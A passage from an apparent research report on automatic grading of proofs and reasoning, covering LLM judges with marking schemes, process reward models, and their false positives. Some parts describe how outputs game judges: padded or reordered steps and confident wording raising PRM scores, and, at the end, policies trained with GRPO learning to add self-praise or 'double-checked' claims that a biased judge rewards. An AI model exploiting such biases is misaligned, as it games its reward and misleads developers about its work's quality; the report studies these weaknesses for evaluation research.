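| GPT-5 Mini | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.31 | +1.81 |
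| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |

The scheme raised agreement with the experts for nine of the 13 graders and lowered it for the last four in the table. GPT-5 Mini's drop is too small to mean much, and on a single attempt it did better with the scheme (0.53) than without it (0.37).

With the marking scheme, average grades rose for 12 of the 13 AI graders, all except Gemini 3 Pro. Far fewer graders lost agreement with the experts. Ten graders were too strict on average without the scheme, and 12 were too generous with it. Whether the change helped depended partly on how strict or generous a grader was without the scheme. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning went from three points too strict to two points too generous, and its agreement with the experts still improved.

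### One problem, two verdicts

The paper's case studies show how a grader can be so generous. Problem 6 involves *n* people and a circle of cupcakes. Each person can cut the circle into *n* runs of neighbouring cupcakes, with each run worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the people can divide the cupcakes so that everyone gets a share worth at least 1 to them.

The correct proof takes one person's runs and draws a graph that links each person to every run worth at least 1 to them. It then uses Hall's theorem, under which everyone can be paired with a different run exactly when every group of people is linked to at least as many runs as there are people in the group. If that condition fails, the proof removes some people and runs, merges what is left and repeats the argument on the smaller problem. The marking scheme gives points for defining the graph, applying Hall's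 theorem and reducing the problem.

One faulty solution links people to single cupcakes worth at least 1 to them, instead of to runs of cupcakes. This fails when, for example, two people value each of four cupcakes at 0.5. Each person can cut the circle into two pairs worth 1 each, and they can share the cupcakes by taking two each. But no single cupcake is worth 1 to either person, so the graph has no links and Hall's theorem cannot match anyone with a cupcake. The rest of the solution depends on this graph, and the experts gave the solution 0.

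Without the marking scheme, GPT-5 Mini gave this solution an average of 0.75 and identified the definition of the graph as the main fatal flaw. With the scheme, the average was 5.62. GPT-5 Mini still gave no points for the graph, but it gave partial credit for Hall's theorem even though it wrote that this step "relies on the erroneous graph formulation".

The experts also gave a 0 to another solution to the same problem, and Kimi-K2.5's grades for that solution changed more than any others in the study. They averaged 0.69 without the marking scheme and were 7 in all 16 attempts with it, and the model's comments changed as much as its grades.

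| Part of the solution | Comment without the scheme | Comment with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The graph | "Fundamental Misunderstanding" | "a viable reformulation" |
| The repeated reduction | "hand-wavy" | "described correctly" |
| The division into cases | Second case "broken" | Both cases handled "rigorously" |

GPT-5 Mini found the flaw but didn't carry it through to the later steps, whereas Kimi-K2.5 no longer reported any flaw. A rule that caps the total after a bad definition could therefore have corrected only GPT-5 Mini's grade.

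The researchers picked these cases because they had the largest gaps, so the effect is usually smaller. Across all 48 solutions, the scheme raised Kimi-K2.5's grades by about three points on average, half the increase in this case.

They conclude that small models match the wording of each line in the marking scheme, while large ones follow the consequences of an error through the whole proof. The evidence that size explains this difference is weak. Kimi-K2.5, which they count as small, has about a trillion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro, one of their large models, gave an average grade of 5.25 to a solution to problem 6 with the single-cupcake flaw. It deducted points for the graph but gave full credit for both later items.

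The scheme may not be the only cause. The graders with the scheme also saw the reference solution, and the faulty solutions were altered versions of correct ones. A grader that compares two nearly identical texts may overlook the few lines that differ. The study did not test the scheme and the reference solution separately, so it can't rule out this explanation.

Asking Gemini 3 Pro the same question repeatedly did little to help. Its 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, so a majority vote mostly repeated its errors. The model did better when it had to write the best possible defence of every grade from 0 to 7 and then rate the defences. Its kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average error fell from +1.4 to +0.3. Some of this improvement came from a rule that settles ties in favour of the lower grade. In one case, the model rated the defences of 5 and 7 equally, and the rule produced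 a 5, which matched the experts' grade.

### Why the scheme helps with ordinary proofs

Marking schemes had the opposite effect on grades when the proofs were models' genuine attempts. Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and had experts grade them with the generated schemes. Six models then graded the same proofs. All six were too generous without help, and became less generous when given the reference solution and scheme. The average error fell from +2.58 to +0.73 for DeepSeek-R1 and from +0.92 to almost zero for o3.

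The improvement was greatest on weak proofs, where over-crediting does the most harm. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 points too many on average when it had no marking scheme or reference solution. It gave one Putnam Competition proof 7 points, with the comment "essentially correct". With the scheme and reference solution, it detected that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's two grades differed most, and 80% of them had a sophisticated presentation but fundamental errors. In these cases, the scheme and reference solution kept o3 from over-crediting polished but flawed proofs.

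The two studies probably disagree because they use different kinds of faulty proofs. A solution with a planted error is an altered version of a correct one, so it still fits the marking scheme's outline. When a model can't solve a problem, its proof often leaves out the key step, and the judge can use the scheme to see what is missing.

Results from Qwen3.5-9B, one grader tested on both kinds of proof, support this explanation. On proofs with planted errors, the reference solution and scheme raised its average error from +0.63 to +3.23. On the proofs that Ma and colleagues collected, the same materials lowered its average error from +1.98 to +1.11 and raised kappa from 0.47 to 0.70. So the scheme is a risk mainly when a wrong proof closely imitates the right one. Such proofs are rare in ordinary work, but a policy might learn to produce them if its reward came from a rubric.

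Some of the benefit in the study by Ma and colleagues also comes from giving the judge the same scheme that the experts used. o3's grades differed from the experts' by an average of 1.33 points when it had only the reference solution, and by 0.96 when it also had the experts' scheme. When the researchers generated new schemes for the same problems, the difference was 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote them. The new schemes therefore produced less than half the improvement that the experts' scheme did, even though the experts had been told not to treat their scheme as a rigid checklist.

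### Errors in both directions

Ma and colleagues' best judge, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the reference solution and marking scheme and takes the median grade. It graded 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. To find out why, the researchers read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' grade by two points or more.

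Many of the over-credited proofs looked complete. One by Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an elaborate argument that assigned heights to paths, but it never verified that the paths don't cross, which the argument requires. ProofGrader gave credit for the framework and its technical vocabulary. In another, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that a certain function is never negative, although simple counterexamples exist. The method fails without that claim, but ProofGrader treated the false claim as a missing justification and gave partial credit.

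The proofs that ProofGrader graded too low often looked worse than they were. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid proof. Human graders marked the final argument, while ProofGrader deducted points for the abandoned attempt. In a geometry solution, o3 mislabelled one point, and ProofGrader treated everything that followed as unproven. Sometimes, because of a single flaw, ProofGrader withheld the points for several checks and also applied a general deduction for a major error, leaving the solution with 0 despite real progress.

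These patterns limit how much a stricter scheme can help. A rule that counts one error against later steps would have lowered the grades for the cupcake proof, but counting errors this way also led ProofGrader to fail a solution over a mislabelled point. The judge has to decide which later steps depend on the error, and the scheme cannot supply the mathematical understanding needed to do that.

The best instructions depended on the model. The o3 judge was more accurate when it could give equal credit for valid alternative methods. Its scores then differed from the experts' by an average of 0.96 points, compared with 1.10 when it had to follow the scheme strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate when it had to follow the scheme strictly (1.23 points compared with 1.34), which also made it less generous.

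The researchers didn't report how often each pattern occurred, so the cases can't establish that polish is the main cause of over-crediting. ProofGrader gave grades that were too high about as often as grades that were too low, so it has no general tendency to inflate them. Its average grade over many proofs would be close to the experts' average, but its grade for a single proof would have roughly a one in four chance of being off by more than a point.

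### Ranking models and grading single proofs

Some of the most impressive figures for automatic grading are also high because they are based on averages. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. They used it to grade solutions by 14 public models to 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad-style problems. Its average grades for the models correlated with human grades at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

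Each point in these correlations is a model's average over 30 problems. If the grader's errors on single proofs were independent and typically about 2 points in either direction, the error in that average would be about 2/√30, or 0.4 points. The 14 models' human grades on the advanced problems also ranged widely, from 2.9% to 65.7% of the available marks, so errors of a few percentage points would rarely change the models' order. On 170 internal systems, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

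Correlation is also unaffected by any error that shifts all models' scores equally. A grader whose only error was adding one point to every average would still have a correlation of 1. This matters because Luong and colleagues report that their grader tends to overestimate.

Their examples of single errors resemble those of ProofGrader. In one solution, a model showed that a quantity A is at least as large as both B and C, and concluded that B is at least as large as C (10 is larger than both 3 and 8, but 3 is not larger than 8). The grader missed this, even though its instructions included a warning about solutions that "pretend" to be correct. In another case, a model found a new method that the guidelines didn't anticipate, but left out one condition in a key lemma. The human grader gave 6 points because the condition was easy to supply, but the automatic grader marked the whole solution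 wrong.

Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human checking when individual grades matter, and they used human grades for their own main results.

A judge can also be good at ranking several answers to one problem. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used ProofGrader to choose the best. Its choices averaged 4.14 points as marked by experts, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices. An o3 judge that could only mark proofs "correct" or "incorrect" reached 2.48, because it could not distinguish an adequate proof from an excellent one. The rubric's finer scale helped with the selection despite errors in individual grades.

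### When the citation is part of the answer

In a legal examination, naming the provision that decides the case is part of the reasoning, whereas the references in this report's earlier citation experiments often added nothing of substance. A judge that ignored citations in a legal examination would grade badly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of grading with essays for a mock Thai bar examination. Three qualified examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers, using the same model answers and official grading regulation.

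Under the regulation, the score depends on both the conclusion and the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 with good reasoning, but at most 1 with unusable reasoning. A wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4, more than a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning.

One question was whether a company was bound by a director's actions. The general rule is in Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, but the exception in Section 1023/1 for people acting in good faith decides the case. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without naming the exception. The regulation doesn't specify whether that omission makes the reasoning unusable or merely incomplete.

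| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The examiners agreed that the conclusions were correct but disagreed about how much the missing provision mattered. The three AI judges in the table also mentioned Section 1023/1 in every explanation, so they had not overlooked it. They had to decide how many points it was worth, which the rubric did not specify.

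Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Over all 15 answers, the examiners reached 0.36 and these three AI judges reached 0.77. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79. The AI judges' higher agreement came almost entirely from those three answers, where the examiners disagreed about the rule itself. The judges' agreement on those answers is not evidence that they were right.

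Of the 26 AI judges, 22 had an average on the disputed answers in or near the range that examiners B and C used, counting averages as low as 5 as near. Three fell between the two readings, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to examiner A. None consistently matched the strict reading. On the first answer, the judges in the table gave 5.5 or 6, which is in the regulation's band for acceptable reasoning and is a compromise that no examiner had chosen.

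The study had only one strict examiner and three disputed answers, so it can't show how common the strict reading is among Thai examiners. But it does show a problem with choosing an AI judge by its agreement with the average human grade. This method would favour judges that share the majority's reading and exclude one that graded like examiner A, although the regulation permits both readings.

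## How process reward models score reasoning steps

A process reward model (PRM) gives each step of a solution a score, usually the probability that the step is correct. Unlike a marking scheme, which an examiner writes for one problem, a PRM works on any problem and has no list of the steps that a solution needs. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, to decide which partial solution a model should continue, or to reward a model during reinforcement learning.

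### Splitting and labelling a solution

Developers have to decide where each step ends before they can score it, and they usually use the text's layout to do so. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line. Others split the text at blank lines. A step can therefore be a single equation or a whole paragraph.

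The steps are then labeled with a method that goes back to Uesato and colleagues, whose annotators marked the first serious mistake in each solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Annotators labeled a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In nearly all of the work, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current version of the PRM had rated highly, because each of these had to contain at least one error that the PRM had missed.

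The PRM is a language model. During training it reads a labelled solution and, at the end of each step, assigns a probability to each possible label. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the annotator's label more probable. Once trained, the PRM can score every step in a single pass through the solution.

### What the first comparisons found

Uesato and colleagues compared their PRM with an outcome-supervised reward model, which learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. A policy trained on human solutions wrote 96 solutions to each grade-school problem, and the researchers used each reward model to select one. The selected answer was wrong for 14.8% of problems with the outcome model and 14.1% with the PRM. Among the right answers, the steps contained a mistake in 4.4% of those selected by the outcome model, 3.5% of those selected by the PRM, and 11.4%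 of those selected by majority vote.

A reward model trained without human step labels did nearly as well as one trained with them. Its scores agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where false steps may be more likely to lead to a highly rated result.

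Lightman and colleagues found a larger difference on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They built their reward models from GPT-4 and had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The PRM chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of an outcome-supervised model and a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent math, physics and chemistry exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

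These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the kind of label was not the only difference between them. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained every reward model on the same solutions and used the large PRM, instead of annotators, to label them. Step labels worked better than final-answer labels at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference because that team had far fewer step labels.

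Uesato and colleagues had people read the steps of the chosen solutions. Lightman and colleagues checked only the final answers, so their 78.2% doesn't measure how many of the chosen solutions had valid steps.

### Combining the step scores

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores for each solution into one score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The main alternative is to use the lowest step score. The choice made little difference in their test (78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum), but it can make a large difference for individual solutions.

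| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten valid steps | Ten at 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Ten steps, one of them false | Nine at 0.97, one at 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Five steps, one of them false | Four at 0.97, one at 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Five empty steps | Five at 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The false step gets 0.90 because it is fluent and looks like the steps around it. When the step scores are multiplied, it lowers the ten-step solution's score by only 0.06. In a real case, Lightman and colleagues' PRM missed a false step in a solution to a problem about two bags, each with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. To find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents, the solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds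 two balls of the colour Alice moved when he picks. The solution therefore gives 1/6 instead of the correct answer, 1/3.

The empty steps might restate the question, announce a plan and then assert an answer. They score well because they contain little to mark as false. Treating neutral labels as positive, as Lightman and colleagues did, encourages this because it doesn't train the PRM to score a step lower for making no progress. Counting neutral steps as negative instead slightly lowered the accuracy of the solutions their PRM chose, from 78.2% to 77.4%.

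The product also favours short solutions, since every extra step multiplies the total by a number below 1. The five-step solution with a false step therefore scores higher than the ten valid steps, 0.80 to 0.74. With the minimum, extra steps don't automatically lower the score, and the valid solution ranks above the one with the false step, 0.97 to 0.90. The empty solution still comes first, by 0.01. Changing how the scores are combined can remove the preference for short solutions, but it can't correct a step score that is too high.

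### Labels estimated from final answers

Hand labelling is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, automated it. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that point eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. If *k* of the eight continuations are right, the step gets one of two labels:

soft label = k / 8

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

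A PRM trained on the hard labels chose a correct answer for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems when given 256 solutions to each from a version of LLaMA2-70B. An outcome-supervised model chose correctly for 40.4% of the problems, and a majority vote for 39.4%.

But these labels record whether a model can still reach the right answer, which isn't the same as whether the step is true. Suppose a step is false, and each continuation has a 20% chance of recovering from it. The chance that at least one of eight recovers is

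1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

so the false step gets the label "correct" 83% of the time. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a step is true but each continuation has only a 5% chance of finishing the problem, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the true step gets the label "incorrect".

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested each in two ways. In the first test, the PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and the researchers checked only the chosen solution's final answer. The second test, ProcessBench, required the PRM to find the first false step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

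| Source of the labels | Training solutions | Right answers chosen | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| An AI judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The one trained on continuations was the best at choosing answers and the worst at finding errors. The differences in the answer column are small, and a majority vote beat all three PRMs with 66.2%. The human labels also came with different solutions, so the cleanest comparison is between the first two rows. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on continuations accepted only 54% of the fully correct solutions, against 95% for the one trained on the AI judge's labels. This would follow from the arithmetic above if correct steps on hard problems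 are often labeled "incorrect". On grade-school problems, where a continuation can usually reach the right answer, the PRM trained on continuations scored best of the three.

Sampling continuations therefore brings back outcome supervision, because the program labels each step by checking only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the step that states the final answer. When that happens, a developer who uses the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution is scoring it by its answer alone.

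To fix this, they kept a training solution only if the AI judge and the continuations pointed to the same step as the first error. About 40% of the solutions met this test, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### How often PRMs accept false steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured over-crediting on PRMBench. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model plants errors of specified types in the benchmark's solutions, and people then verify them. The last column gives the false positive rate for steps.

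| Model | Right steps accepted | False steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o, used as a judge | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

GenPRM-7B rejects nearly half of the correct steps. The other process reward models accept most correct steps, but they also accept a large share of the incorrect ones.

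Agrawal and colleagues trace this to unbalanced labels. Only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct, but 73% of the labelled steps are, because a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake. Standard training scores each step separately and penalises a PRM more the less probability it gave the correct label. A PRM that couldn't tell correct steps from incorrect ones would minimise its penalty by giving every step a score of 0.73, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would accept them all. A PRM that can partly tell them apart will still lean towards accepting a step when it is uncertain.

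The explanation is plausible, but the PRM800K figures don't apply directly to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Zhang and colleagues trained that model on labels from continuations and an AI judge, and its training data may have had a different balance.

PRISM, the remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, trains a PRM on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair follow the same partial solution, and one is right and the other wrong. The training loss is

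L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ is the score of the right step, r₋ is the score of the wrong one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the right step pulls ahead, so the overall proportion of right steps no longer matters. To get more pairs without more annotation, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and used them as wrong next steps. Such a step may be perfectly true, but it comes before the work that supports it. This should teach a PRM to notice gaps, though it could also teach it to penalise legitimate shortcuts.

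PRISM lowered the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 69.3% to 47.1%. Ordinary training on an enlarged dataset lowered it only to 67.0%, and training on pairs without the added steps lowered it to about 61%, so most of the improvement required both the pairs and the added steps. PRISM also raised the share of right steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Acceptance still became more informative, because a right step was 1.9 times as likely as a false one to be accepted, up from 1.4 times with the original PRM.

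Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade because they regard false positives as the more harmful error. Suppose a reward model only accepts or rejects solutions, and a developer picks at random from a very large number of accepted ones. The chance of picking a right solution follows the same formula as the chance that a step is right after passing a model's own check. If the reward model accepts no wrong solutions, this chance is 100% however many right ones it rejects, and the developer only has to sample more. If it accepts some wrong solutions, further sampling doesn't raise the chance. For example, when 30% of solutions are right and the reward model accepts all of them along with 20% of the wrong ones, the chance stays at 68%.

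The researchers conclude that false negatives only slow a search down, but their proof assumes there are no false positives. If the reward model in the example also rejected half of the right solutions, the limit would fall from 68% to 52%. Every PRM in the table accepts many false steps, so rejecting valid work is likely to lower its limit too.

PRISM usually improved accuracy. In mathematics and programming, the gains were up to 33% when the PRM chose among finished solutions and up to 22% when it guided a model step by step. Results were less consistent when PRISM was used as a training reward for a small policy. Compared with training on the original PRM, accuracy was higher on grade-school problems (42.5% versus 31.2%) but slightly lower on two of the other five benchmarks.

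### Scores that move when correctness does not

A PRM's score can also change when nothing relevant to correctness has changed. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) generated solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, planted an error in about half of the solutions, and kept 4,687. They then inserted steps that restated or re-verified earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". Each change was meant to leave the answer and the logic intact. The table shows how often each one raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

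| PRM | Repeated steps | Reordered steps | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Confident wording, the most obvious of the three procedural cues, had a much smaller effect than repetition or order on four of the five PRMs. RLHFlow-PRM looks robust, but its scores correlated only weakly with correctness to begin with (0.10, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the others).

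Human reviewers checked a sample of the altered solutions and found that reordering had damaged the reasoning in 11% of cases. The researchers removed these failures, but others may remain. Any that do would justify a lower score, while the table counts only score increases.

The effect of repetition depends on how a developer combines the scores. Shihab and colleagues' analysis assumes an average. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds *m* steps with an average of r̄ₐ, the overall average changes by

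m / (k + m) × (r̄ₐ − r̄)

When step scores are averaged, padding raises a weak solution's score the most. Ten steps that average 0.60 rise to 0.72 when someone adds five restatements scored at 0.95, while ten steps that average 0.90 rise only to 0.92. With the product or the minimum, an added step can't raise the total unless it changes how the PRM scores the steps around it, because no score is above 1. A developer who is worried about padding therefore has a reason to avoid the average.

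Shihab and colleagues also asked a general-purpose model, Llama 3 8B, to judge the steps directly. Its judgements were somewhat less closely linked to correctness than those of the best PRMs, but the alterations hardly affected that link. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines how PRMs hold up against deliberate attempts to exploit them.

### Right answers that hide invalid steps

In all of these cases, a step gets credit because it looks right, but a step can also get credit because the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a policy trained only on final answers. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The policy calculates that he uses 6 masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and correctly answers 12.

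Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 solutions of this general kind. Each reaches the right answer, or the answer to the original problem, through one of four flaws:

- The problem has lost a fact that the solution goes on to use.
- The steps are in random order.
- An essential step is missing.
- The argument is circular and asserts the answer in learned language.

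Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The models had little trouble with the underlying mathematics. Each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of valid solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. But OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2% of flawed solutions with correct answers, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%.

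One circular solution addresses a problem that asks how many trucks someone owns, given 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the number is "axiomatically mandated to be 20". GPT-6 Astra wrote that the named principles justified nothing, but it credited the solution with sufficient reasoning and gave it full marks. The full marks have some basis, because the solution also mentions that 20, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60. This is a fair check of the answer, though it doesn't show where 20 came from.

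The same doubt applies to some of the other flaws. Every model did poorly on missing steps, but a teacher might accept a solution that skips an easy subtraction. The grading instructions listed "logical leaps" as an error, but none of the six worked examples showed one. People also performed close to chance on missing steps.

The 195 adults in the human comparison worked only on grade-school problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. The gap between those two rates was much smaller than it was for most of the models. The adults were also harsher, marking down 17% of the valid solutions.

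To test whether the correct final answer was causing the leniency, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed their verdict in 51% to 87% of cases. The reversals are correct, since the change adds an error, but they show that the models had accepted the invalid steps partly because of the final answer.

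PRMs are meant to check reasoning steps, but those tested by Sun and colleagues missed many flawed solutions that had right answers. The researchers rejected a solution whenever its lowest step score fell below 0.5. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps. Two other PRMs and a fourth model built for judging caught fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers, with the lowest at 41.6%.

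The researchers suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. A PRM may give too little weight to what came before a step, so it accepts a true statement that doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Training labels based on continuations may also be at fault. When a solution skips a step, a strong model can fill in the missing work and still reach the right answer, so the gap gets the label "correct".

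### What more sampling does to invalid reasoning

Unlike Sun and colleagues, who planted flaws, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws that models produce on their own in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They had Llama and Qwen models write up to 256 solutions per problem, used reward models to choose among the solutions or to guide the writing, and checked the final answers with a program. People then read the chosen solutions that had correct answers and looked for skipped reasoning, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, ignoring minor slips that didn't affect the answer. The problems came from MATH, three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and an olympiad-level benchmark.

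More sampling raised both the share of right answers and the share of solutions that were right throughout, but the gap between the two persisted. Invalid reasoning behind right answers was more common on harder problems, and more common in the general-purpose Llama models than in the Qwen models specialised for mathematics. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

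Llama's solution to one AIME problem has seven steps, with headings such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes" and "Simplify the formula". Under each heading it describes what it will do, but it never writes a formula or calculates anything. It then gives the right answer, 245, which it may have memorized, since the problem is from 2022. On another problem, a Qwen model gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.31758, when the true value is about 3.847. Its final answer, 3, was still right because the problem asked only for the whole-number part.

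The gap was widest for a measure called pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Simple arithmetic shows why this is risky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would "solve" about 23% of the problems:

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and two open models to identify which of 453 solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and none did so reliably. They didn't test models that write long reasoning traces.

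### Choosing between step scores and answer checks

Where an answer key exists, checking the answer should come first. Fluent steps don't affect a program that only compares two numbers, so it would reject the solution about Alice and Bob however highly a PRM had scored it. Step scores are then useful for choosing among solutions that share the right answer. Uesato and colleagues' results support this order, since their reward models reduced the share of right answers with faulty steps from 11.4% to about 4%. A PRM used this way needs testing on invalid solutions with right answers, because the answer check will already have removed all the other invalid ones.

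If there is no answer key and the developer only wants the most likely answer, a majority vote is worth trying before building a PRM. Voting did better than the PRM in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but clearly worse in Lightman and colleagues' comparison, which used a much larger PRM and had many more solutions to choose from.

Proofs, advice and other work without a single short answer can't be checked against an answer key or decided by a vote. A developer has to depend on the step scores, and so needs to know how often the PRM accepts a false step. How often it selects the right final answer on other problems is not a reliable guide to this, as the reversed rankings in Zhang and colleagues' tests show.

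Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. The final answer to a math problem is usually a reliable measure, but whether it is complete depends on who will use the solution. Someone who only needs to know how many masks to buy can use Tyrion's 12, but a student learning to solve such problems also needs the steps to be right.

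## What models learn when trained against these judges

When a judge grades a fixed set of answers, its biases affect only those answers, but a policy trained on its scores learns to produce more and more of the answers that the judge overrates.

In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. Each answer then gets an advantage:

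Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose eight answers are equally good, but one says that the author double-checked it, and the judge gives that answer an extra 0.1 points out of 10. The bonus hardly matters in a single grade, but in GRPO it gives the answer an advantage of about 2.6. A bonus of five points would give the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the bonus. Real answers differ in quality, so a small bonus usually counts for less than this. But it still rewards the claim of double-checking at every step, and the policy learns to add that claim to good and bad answers alike. The claim then carries no information,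 as in the earlier Bayes example once every answer reported a check.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this process with biases they had planted. One AI judge gave each answer a "clean" score, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a set format, a blessing or praise for itself. This bonus was large, since the researchers counted any clean score above 0.5 as a success. In six of eight runs, the total score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. Qwen3-4B, the model being trained, scored 42.8 on the medical benchmark HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training on clean scores alone, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

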